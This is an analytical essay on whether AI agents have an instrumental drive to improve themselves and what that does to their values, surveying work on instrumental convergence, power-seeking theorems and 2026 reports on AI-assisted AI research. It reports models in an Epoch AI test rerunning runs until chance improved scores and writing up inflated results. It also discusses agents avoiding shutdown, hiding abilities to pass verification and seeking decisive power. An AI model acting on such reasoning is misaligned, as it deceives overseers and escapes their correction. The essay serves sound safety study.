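# The drive toward self-improvement in AI agents and what it does to their values

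## What counts as self-improvement, and what counts as a drive

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-improvement means that a system raises its ability to reach its goals, either by changing itself or by building a new system. The idea is as old as the field. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, notes that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference already listed it among the aspects of AI to study. Most later writers start from the version that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

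Good's argument is about whether a machine could design a better machine. It doesn't give the machine a reason to do so. Some four decades later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that a system has a reason to improve itself whatever its goal is, because a more capable system reaches its goal more often. His proposal raises two questions: whether this reason is as general as it looks, and what happens to the values people gave a system once it starts to change itself. Both questions depend on a few terms that writers use differently.

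### Goals, utility and intended values

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because doing so helps with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It might also pursue a better camera, but it would drop that goal as soon as it found a way to count without one. Bostrom expects agents to routinely revise their instrumental goals as they learn, but not their final goals.

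Much of the theory describes agents in terms of expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Take a delivery agent whose utility is the number of parcels it delivers today. If it sets off now, it has a 70% chance of delivering 100 parcels and a 30% chance of getting stuck and delivering 40, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If it first spends an hour improving its route planner, it has a 90% chance of delivering 95 and a 10% chance of delivering 40, which gives 89.5. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore improves the planner. If the improvement took so long that the agent could deliver at most 85 parcels, the expected utility of improving the planner would be only 80.5, and the agent would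 set off now instead.

Intended values are the goals and limits that the designers meant the system to have. They can differ from the system's final goals, because designers may build in something other than what they meant. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot with a register that records how many games it has won. If the designers want the robot to win games but define its utility as the number in the register, the robot does best by raising the number without playing.

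Today's leading AI systems are language models, which are large neural networks. Developers train them mostly on text and don't write a utility function into them, so some readers will object to speaking of their "goals". In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) answers that nothing is lost by treating such words as metaphors, since a system that carries out complex plans toward an objective will act as if it had goals. That seems right for predicting behavior, and the arguments about self-improvement depend only on such predictions.

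### Drives without urges

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted." These include tendencies to improve oneself, protect one's utility function from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. The definition does not refer to any feeling or urge. A system that goes against a drive in this sense accepts a lower expected utility than it could have had.

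Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower may sometimes resist. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The complaint is fair, since Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) likens the tendencies to "human or animal drives." The distinction affects what one expects to happen, because hunger comes back whether or not eating serves any plan, while the reason to file a tax return disappears if the tax does. If self-improvement is more like filing a tax return, then an agent's circumstances can remove the reason for it, for instance by making improvement take a lot of resources or by giving the agent good help from elsewhere.

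Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals share some of the same instrumental goals. "Drive" is still the common word, and it is harmless if one keeps Omohundro's definition in mind. But the definition makes it hard to interpret a trained model that shows no tendency to improve itself. The model's behavior alone does not show whether Omohundro was wrong about such systems or the developers trained the tendency out.

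### Five kinds of self-improvement

A program can change itself without improving. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code only to escape detection, as Roman Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, puts changes to a system's software and changes to its hardware into a single class of action. That class is too broad for questions about values, because some improvements leave a system's goals unchanged and others can hardly avoid affecting them.

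The simplest improvement is more computing power or speed, which leaves the program and its goals unchanged but may change its behavior. Omohundro's badly specified chess robot might play honest chess while it can consider only chess moves, then discover the register once it has the computing power to search more widely. To its owners, this would look like a change of goal, even though its goal had always been the register.

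Improving an agent's tools, memory or instructions may or may not change its goals. An AI agent in 2026 typically consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model written instructions, stores its notes and lets it run searches or code. Adding a calculator doesn't change the agent's goals. New instructions can change them outright, because instructions often state what the agent is to pursue, and a stored note that misdescribes the task can have the same effect. An agent may also be able to make this kind of change in place of a deeper one. Omohundro suggested that a system unable to alter its own source code might build "an interpreted layer on top of its basic layer" and make its changes there.

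Whether rewriting an agent's code changes its goal depends largely on where the goal is in the code. If the goal is in one clearly marked place, a rewrite can leave it unchanged. But designers may leave the goal implicit, "buried, encoded in an algorithm," as Omohundro puts it. A human or machine that speeds up the algorithm may then change the goal without noticing.

A language model's goals are almost entirely in its weights rather than its code. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Retraining them is therefore the most likely way to change a model's goals by accident. The same weights carry the model's skills and its dispositions, and nobody can yet isolate the ones that matter for its goals and train only the rest. A developer who trains a model to write better code might also make it more willing to cheat on the tests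 for that code.

A newly built successor has only the goals its builder manages to give it, so an AI that builds one faces the same problem its own designers faced, of getting intended values into a new system. "Successor" here also covers the system that results from a self-modification. Building a successor may not count as *self*-improvement at all. Yampolskiy raises the same puzzle about any system that replaces most of its code from one generation to the next, and suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Bostrom reaches a similar view from the agent's side, arguing that because software can copy itself and switch bodies, the survival of one particular body may matter little to it, while the continuity of its goals may matter a good deal.

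Improvement is recursive when it also raises the ability to make further improvements. By Yampolskiy's account, engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. Software improvements do not always compound either. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimizes other programs for speed and then runs on its own source code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and soon nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a chain of slightly better AIs leads to superintelligence, but Yampolskiy reports that the proof assumes each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next system. Roughly speaking, the changes most likely to compound (new code, new weights, new systems) can also disturb a system's goals, while extra hardware by itself does neither.

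### Learning and acquiring resources

Ordinary learning also makes an agent more successful, and there is no sharp line between it and self-improvement. The delivery agent is learning when it finds out that a bridge is closed, because it gains a new belief and uses it the way it always uses beliefs. It is improving itself when it changes how it plans routes and so does better on roads it has never seen. Programs that learn how to learn fall in between, with one part of the system adjusting another by a fixed method. The abstract of Omohundro's *Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* describes systems that improve themselves "by learning from their own operation." Learning and self-improvement are especially hard to separate in neural networks, since training can store a fact and alter a general skill by adjusting the same weights. A useful test is how widely a change raises the agent's ability.

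Resource acquisition is easier to distinguish from self-improvement, because an agent can collect money, energy and raw materials without changing itself. Bostrom treats cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition as separate instrumental goals. Self-improvement and resource acquisition often occur together. An agent that buys processors acquires a resource, and it improves itself when it starts running on them. But an agent can have reason to do only one. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Such an agent might still want money to pay the experts.

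### Improvement that an agent chooses and improvement that people assign

The delivery agent's owners told it to deliver parcels, and it rewrote its route planner because that would get more parcels delivered. It chose self-improvement, unasked, as a means to another goal. If its owners had told it to write itself a better planner, the change to the code could have been identical, but it would have been assigned self-improvement, which developers or users ask for.

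Omohundro's claim that AI systems will have a drive to improve themselves is about self-improvement that an agent chooses, as is Salib's contrary claim that AI will not want to improve itself. An AI that builds a better AI on request shows that it can, but not whether it would do so unprompted. If Salib is right, that is limited comfort as long as developers keep assigning the work, unless the systems refuse it. Retraining may also shift a model's goals, regardless of who initiated it. Mixed cases will be common. For example, an agent might accept an assignment to improve its planner and then take computing power that nobody offered.

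Yampolskiy instead classifies self-improvement by who does the work. It is direct if the system makes all the modifications itself, and indirect if, for example, a human scientist works alongside it. Assigned improvement can be direct or indirect.

In late 2026, AI self-improvement is mostly indirect, and it is moving fast. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, use Claude to help develop its next versions. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks between August and October examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively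 estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Tasks with clear answers may also make the models look more capable than they are. Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, if the doubling is real, the researchers themselves must have sped up by more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that their labor is only one input to progress, alongside computing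 power for experiments and for training, and estimates that their speedup is perhaps tenfold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the figure very uncertain.

METR also found that AI cannot yet do the most important work in training a model without substantial human involvement. An October test by the research group Epoch AI supports this finding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method, unknown to either model, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved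 no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models that already knew the human method came closer to matching it but still fell short.

This work covered only one method and a handful of models, so it is limited evidence about AI research in general. But it is more consistent with METR's finding than it may seem, because people at Anthropic choose the research directions and can throw out bad results. Epoch AI did not involve people until the end, when its researchers had to check every claim by hand.

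## The argument that any goal gives a reason to become more capable

The models in Epoch AI's test worked on AI because researchers told them to. Omohundro's argument is about a machine with no such instructions. The standard example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. Omohundro chose chess because the goal is simple and seems harmless. He expects the robot to redesign itself, although its owners presumably expect it just to play chess.

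### The chess robot

Omohundro made the argument in several papers and talks in 2007 and 2008. The wording varies, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot picks whichever available action it expects to lead to the most wins.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the available actions.
3. A better algorithm makes all of the robot's later play stronger, so the benefit lasts as long as the robot does.
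4. Therefore the robot will improve its algorithms.

The argument doesn't depend on the goal being chess. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) contains the strongest version of the argument, that as AI gets more powerful, "any AI will want to become self-improving."

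Most of the argument's force comes from the lasting benefit of improvement. If improving its route planner would leave the delivery agent time for at most 85 parcels, and it counts only today's parcels, it expects to lose 1.5 by improving, so it sets off at once. But if its utility also counts tomorrow's parcels, the better planner will be ready from the start of that day. The agent will then have a 90% chance of delivering all 100 parcels and a 10% chance of delivering 40, for an expected 94 rather than 82. Improving loses 1.5 expected parcels today but gains 12 tomorrow and another 12 on every day after that.

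Less obviously, the argument also assumes that the robot can choose to change itself and can work out that the change would win it more games. Omohundro limits the argument to "sufficiently powerful" systems, but Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, reads it as a claim about AIs of the kind that already exist. An ordinary chess program would refute that claim, because it only compares legal moves and so never considers rewriting its own search routine.

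Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and better algorithms would help you play better, then you should try to improve your algorithms. The post sets aside a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. The conditional is hard to dispute, but it is weaker than a claim about any AI. A chess robot has reason to improve its algorithms only if the extra games it wins outnumber the games it misses while working on them. Omohundro observed in 2013 that improving efficiency uses resources once but benefits a system over its whole lifetime. This is a good reason to think improvement will often be worthwhile, but not always.

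### Why the robot would study itself first

A bad change lasts for the robot's whole future, just as a good one does. A change that subtly altered the robot's goal would spoil everything it did afterward, as judged by its current goal. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to deliberate carefully and build a detailed model of themselves before they change anything.

Omohundro also expects a self-improving robot to write its goal down as an explicit utility function. Its designers may have left the goal implicit in its code. The robot can foresee that later versions of itself will make changes too, and they can serve its present goal only if they know what it is.

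Omohundro also predicts that all self-improving systems will become more and more like the rational agent of economic theory, whatever design they started from. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere it liked better. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can rule out all losses of this kind only by acting as if it maximized expected utility. Animals keep many such weaknesses, because evolution removes only those that cause trouble in practice. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A self-improving system would look for its weaknesses before they cause trouble.

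This prediction is weaker than the argument about better algorithms. Bostrom points out that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, make a similar point about people, who fall for extended warranties but don't usually lose money to the same trick repeatedly. They add that real agents can only approximate the ideal, since calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing. The chess robot's reason to improve does not depend on this theorem, though, because a robot with slightly incoherent preferences still wins more games if it searches better.

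### Bostrom's more cautious version

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats Omohundro's and Bostrom's work as a single theory, but Bostrom claims noticeably less than Omohundro about self-improvement. Bostrom argues that "cognitive enhancement", meaning improvements in rationality and intelligence, tends to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects cognitive enhancement to be an instrumental goal for "many types of intelligent agent", but spends most of the discussion on exceptions.

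Some of them arise because intelligence and knowledge take time and effort to acquire, and then take up storage and processing. An agent may not find them worthwhile if it can rely on expert advice or if its goal needs little thought. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The animal needs intelligence to find the rock but not after it has settled there.

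Other exceptions would hold even if improvement took no time or resources. In the usual formal models, information can never have negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it knows. But Bostrom notes that these models assume, often wrongly, that the agent places no value on knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and that other agents can't see into it. Without those assumptions, knowing less can be an advantage. A robber has little reason to threaten a bank clerk who plainly doesn't know the combination to the safe. The same seems to be true of abilities. If people will connect an AI to a power grid only after verifying that it can't break into computers, then an AI that wants the connection has a reason not to learn how.

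Bostrom doesn't estimate how often these exceptions apply, which is an empirical question. The effect of cost, however, is easy to calculate in a simple case.

### When improvement pays for itself

Suppose an agent has T periods in which to work, and in each one it produces one unit of whatever it values. If it never improves, it ends up with T units. Alternatively, it can spend the first k periods improving itself, during which it produces nothing. In each remaining period it then produces 1 + g units, where g is the gain as a fraction. Improvement pays only if

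(T − k)(1 + g) > T,

which is the same as

T > k(1 + g)/g.

If the improvement takes 10 periods and raises output by 20%, the threshold is 10 × 1.2/0.2 = 60 periods. An agent with 50 periods would produce 48 units if it improved and 50 if it didn't. With 100 periods it would produce 108 rather than 100, and with 1,000 periods, 1,188 rather than 1,000. If the agent with 100 periods does 40 periods of ordinary work first, it has 60 left and no longer gains anything by improving.

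| Periods spent improving (k) | Gain in output (g) | Improvement pays if T is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6 |
| 10 | 20% | 60 |
| 50 | 20% | 300 |
| 10 | 1% | 1,010 |
| 10 | 5% | 210 |
| 10 | 100% | 20 |

The threshold is proportional to k, the time the improvement takes. It rises steeply as the gain shrinks, and it stays above k however large the gain is, because the agent needs some time left to use the improvement.

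The formula also shows when an agent should stop improving itself. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that optimizes its own code gained 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second. If each pass took 10 periods, the second would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than 343 periods left. An agent that started with 100 would make one pass and then start its task. Omohundro himself made the general point at Stanford that a system has to divide its resources between doing its task and thinking about how to do it better, and that eventually acting has the higher expected utility.

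An agent that values the present over the future has less reason to start improving itself. Suppose it gives each period's output 2% less weight than the period before. Delaying an endless stream of output by 10 periods then cuts its value to about 82% of what it was, and a 20% gain in output raises that to only 98%. The agent is therefore better off not making the improvement, however long it runs. A 2% chance in each period that someone will permanently switch the agent off has the same effect, assuming the agent can't change that chance.

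Copying has the opposite effect. If ten copies of the agent work side by side, one can take 10 periods off to find an improvement that all ten then adopt. The group loses the same 10 periods of work as before, but the benefit is ten times as large, so the threshold drops from 60 periods to 15. People can't share a skill this way, since each student has to learn it again.

### Goals that can be finished

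So far the agent has always wanted more units. Suppose instead that it wants exactly 40 by period 100. It can already produce them in 40 periods, so being able to produce 108 doesn't help. If it also wants to finish early, improving would slow it down, because 10 periods of improvement and about 33 of work add up to about 43. With a target of 80 units, improving would let it finish in about 77 periods instead of 80. The break-even point is again 60, but now the task must exceed 60 units for improving to save time.

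A limited goal can also give an agent a very strong reason to improve if the goal is just beyond its current abilities. An agent that needs 105 units by period 100 will fail as it is and succeed if it improves.

Bostrom complicates this with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less than the last, but an agent that maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do will keep checking. Bostrom uses the example to explain why an agent with a modest goal might acquire resources without limit, but the reasoning seems to apply to self-improvement too. The agent that finishes its 40 units in period 40 has 60 idle periods, which it could use to get better at inspecting its work.

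Subtracting a little utility for every period of activity would be enough to prevent this, because further checks would soon lose more utility than they gain. A target alone, such as 32 paperclips or 40 units, may not be enough.

### The first superintelligence

Bostrom describes one situation in which a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly. The agent's final goals are "fairly unbounded", so it can always use more resources, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Being first might give it a decisive advantage and let it shape, as it prefers, the future of life from Earth and any resources that life can reach in space.

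Both T and g in the formula are then enormous, so almost no cost is too high. An agent that expects rivals also has reason to hurry, because if another system gets there first, it may never get to use its improvements. Both of Bostrom's conditions matter. The chess robot's goal of winning as many games as possible is unbounded, but if far stronger systems already exist, the robot has no prospect of being first. Its reason to improve then depends on the ordinary calculation of costs and gains.

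AI systems between the harmless robot and the first superintelligence might be able to overpower people but couldn't be sure of succeeding. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that the drives are less threatening in such systems, because a lower chance of winning makes conflict less attractive compared with cooperation. Suppose an AI values successful aggression at 100, failed aggression at 0 and cooperation at 60. It does better by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people can raise the value of cooperation to 90, it needs a chance above 90%. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands for resources people can satisfy cheaply, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap in value between cooperation and successful aggression.

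Shulman's comment is about conflict, but it also bears on how an agent would improve itself. Omohundro expects the chess robot's need for computing power and money to motivate "breaking into computers and robbing banks." A robot that thought it would probably get caught would have the same reason to improve, but it would do better to ask its owners for a faster processor.

### A prediction or a warning

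Armstrong and colleagues examined Omohundro's paper as one of five famous predictions about AI. They separate a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They judge the weak claim almost certainly true, because the chess computer gets better at every step at achieving the goal its programmers gave it, and nothing in its programming rules the behavior out. The strong claim needs further assumptions, for example that one can generalize meaningfully about nearly all realistic AIs.

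Armstrong and colleagues' main evidence against the strong claim is that many people don't want to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense, though some do. They rarely try to become more rational, and some trade cognitive ability for other pleasures. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, as some philosophers argue, then some AIs should be equally uninterested in improving themselves. The strong claim therefore requires assuming either that superintelligent AIs would differ from a large part of humanity, or that these people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find this assumption plausible but see no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

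They also posted the analysis online, as *AI prediction case study 5*, and the comments include two good replies. One is that people forgo self-improvement because learning takes them a lot of time and effort, their productive lives are short, and they discount the future heavily, rarely by less than 5% a year. These are the same quantities as in the example above. At 5% a year, ten years of full-time study for a 20% gain in output is a bad investment even for someone who will live forever. Few of these constraints need apply to an AI. The other reply is that a person who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end. This doesn't show that rationality is useless, just as spending savings on a trip to Tahiti doesn't show that money is useless.

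These replies support the conditional claim that an agent has reason to improve itself when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They don't support the claim about any AI, because they explain human behavior by drawbacks that some AIs will also face. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's paper is much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also suggest using it as a simplified model, the way economists use supply and demand curves. Designers could then explain how and why a particular system departs from the model, and whether that makes the system safer.

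That seems the right way to use the argument, and the break-even formula shows what to look for. An AI agent that has an hour to fix one software bug, and keeps nothing afterward, has little reason to improve itself beyond what the bug requires. If its owners give the same agent a permanent memory, run a thousand copies of it, and tell it to increase the company's sales for as long as it can, it has a strong reason to become more capable. Whether it would act on that reason also depends on how its developers trained it.

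## Whether what is useful will be pursued

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence contains an inference. Because certain things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, he concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the two halves as separate claims. He adds a third, much stronger one, which he thinks the usual argument for an AI catastrophe needs. Thorstad writes about instrumental goals in general, and power in particular. Applied to capability, his claims are:

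- Goal Realization: being more capable would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to try to become more capable.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue capability to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

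Thorstad uses bank robbery to show why Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a coding agent might fix bugs faster if it took over the company's whole computing cluster, but it could still choose not to because it also values staying within its budget.

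One can write such scruples into an agent's utility function as drawbacks. The example then fits the claim that an agent has reason to improve itself when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But it also shows that much depends on what else the agent values. The break-even formula leaves this out, since time is the only drawback it includes.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires values that are badly wrong. Thorstad points out that a system that valued green-tea drinking slightly too much would be misaligned, but that alone is no reason to expect a catastrophe. A dangerous agent might instead show what he calls rapid swamping, in which it values some goal so strongly that the amount of it the agent could feasibly achieve outweighs the disvalue it places on human disempowerment. This could happen even if the agent gives disempowerment a large negative value, provided nothing limits how much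 the other goal can count. A more capable agent can also feasibly achieve more of that goal.

Thorstad sees little reason to expect such agents. Many known cases of trained systems with wrong goals involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open. He also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weak evidence about what a model would do hours into a long task, when nobody is asking about its ethics.

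### Resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will pursue instrumental goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a universe into regions and let an agent act in each. Actions can use up or produce resources, such as energy. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions.

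Their central theorem is about a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. Suppose some course of action there yields at least as many resources as it uses, and those resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

Their example is a universe made of bits, where an agent can destroy a bit by burning it to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Regions A and B each contain four 0s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in A and doesn't care about B. If it leaves B alone, it has to burn two bits of A to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns all of B, it can turn all of A into 1s, for a utility of 4. It therefore burns B, although destroying B is not its goal.

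Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the theorem to agents that care a little about the region. If the agent valued an untouched B at 1, leaving B alone would give it 2 + 1 = 3, and it would still do better by burning B. If it valued an untouched B at 3, leaving B alone would give it 5, so it would not burn B.

A self-improvement that gains the agent more than it uses up fits this pattern, because a faster algorithm, like a stock of energy, takes work to get and then lets the agent do more. But utility in this model depends only on the final state, not on how long the agent takes to reach it, so the model can't represent the delivery agent that does better by setting off at once.

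### What "most goals" means

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) counted the goals that favor each move an agent could make, rather than assuming a particular goal. Thorstad explains and criticizes this approach in detail.

A robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it reaches a dock, where it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it enters a hallway, from which it can go on to the kitchen or the garden and stay there. Suppose it cares only about where it ends up. Leaving out ties, there are six ways to rank the three places:

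| Best | Second | Worst | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Kitchen | Garden | Left |
| Dock | Garden | Kitchen | Left |
| Kitchen | Dock | Garden | Right |
| Kitchen | Garden | Dock | Right |
| Garden | Dock | Kitchen | Right |
| Garden | Kitchen | Dock | Right |

Turning right is optimal for four of the six goals simply because two of the three places lie that way. If nine places lay to the right and one to the left, turning right would be optimal for nine-tenths of the goals.

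Turner and colleagues prove a result about agents that move among a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They start with any assignment of rewards to states and form other goals by swapping the rewards around. If two moves lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of the other's options with different states playing the same roles, then at least as many of the rearranged goals favor the move that leads to more options as favor the other move. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one option, so they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid it. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

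Thorstad doubts that rearranging the values an agent assigns to outcomes reveals much about any actual agent. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, without making him any more dangerous. Developers likewise train AI systems toward particular goals, however imperfectly, so the share of all possible goals that favor an action is not the probability that a trained system will favor it.

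The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most goals would then favor entering Dreamland. Similarly, if the robot's dock had five bays, there would be seven places to end up, and turning right would be optimal for only two-sevenths of the rankings. Replying that no sensible robot would care which bay it was in means giving up the assumption that every ranking deserves equal weight, which the original count also needed.

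### What the theorems leave out

Both results are about agents that already choose optimally. A trained system may never consider the optimal move, or may have learned to avoid it. Later theorems, including one by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), deal with trained agents. But the philosopher Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that all of this work still relies on fairly specific assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions they face.

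Assuming that an agent is optimal is an even bigger problem for claims about self-improvement. An agent that already makes the best possible choice every time can't get better at choosing. It can only gain more options. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can model "intelligence enhancement" only crudely. For example, an agent that normally acts once every hundred turns might act more often once it has acquired certain resources. This is a reasonable model of faster hardware, but it leaves out changes such as rewriting the planner or retraining the weights, and the risk that those changes will alter the agent's goal.

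They also suggest that a theory of agents with limited computing power might reveal further instrumental goals, such as acquiring more computing power or becoming more rational. These goals matter most for self-improvement, but the theorems don't cover them.

### Comparing upgrades without knowing the goal

Tarsney looks for a more general result. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but he assumes almost nothing about what it values. He favors no outcome in advance and excludes only agents that are indifferent among all outcomes. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

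The clearest case is when one position offers every option another does, and more. Suppose the robot can reach only the dock, but could first learn to open the door to the hallway without giving anything up. It could still go to the dock afterward. Learning is better under four of the six rankings and no worse under the other two, so if the robot chooses at random when indifferent, it learns with probability five-sixths. Tarsney proves that in cases like this, an agent with unknown goals is always more likely than not to choose the position with more options.

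He applies the same reasoning to cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more information from its evidence. The agent can always ignore the new information and act as it would have before, so free information never narrows its options. This argument is probably the best formal support for Goal Realization as applied to capability.

It has two limits, though. Improvements usually require giving something up, and Tarsney makes the standard assumption that the agent is certain its utilities won't change. An agent about to rewrite itself may not be certain of this.

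The comparison gets harder when each position offers something that the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and with four it could describe a choice between two upgrades. Upgrade A lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Upgrade B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

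Whether upgrade A or upgrade B is better depends on what the agent wants. An agent that is equally happy with every outcome except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B.

This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain near-absolute power. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek a position from which it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless getting there required a very large sacrifice or its prospects were already very good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that. His conclusion fits Bostrom's view that the prospect of becoming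 the first superintelligence gives an agent an unusually strong reason to improve itself.

### Having a capability and pursuing it

An agent usually has to work for an upgrade. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and he might fail. Likewise, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to enhance its cognition first, because that would only delay the milk.

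Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would find such costs much lower. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. His answer seems right about scruples but less convincing about time, because if an improvement takes minutes rather than years, the delay is shorter whatever the agent wants.

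Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are random and works out which choices the agent would tend to make. It is equally likely to choose either of any two options, but among three or more it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an option that could lead to many outcomes is an average over all of them, so that option is seldom the best one available. Gallow thinks this bias may count against cognitive enhancement, since an agent can't know what choices it will make once it is smarter.

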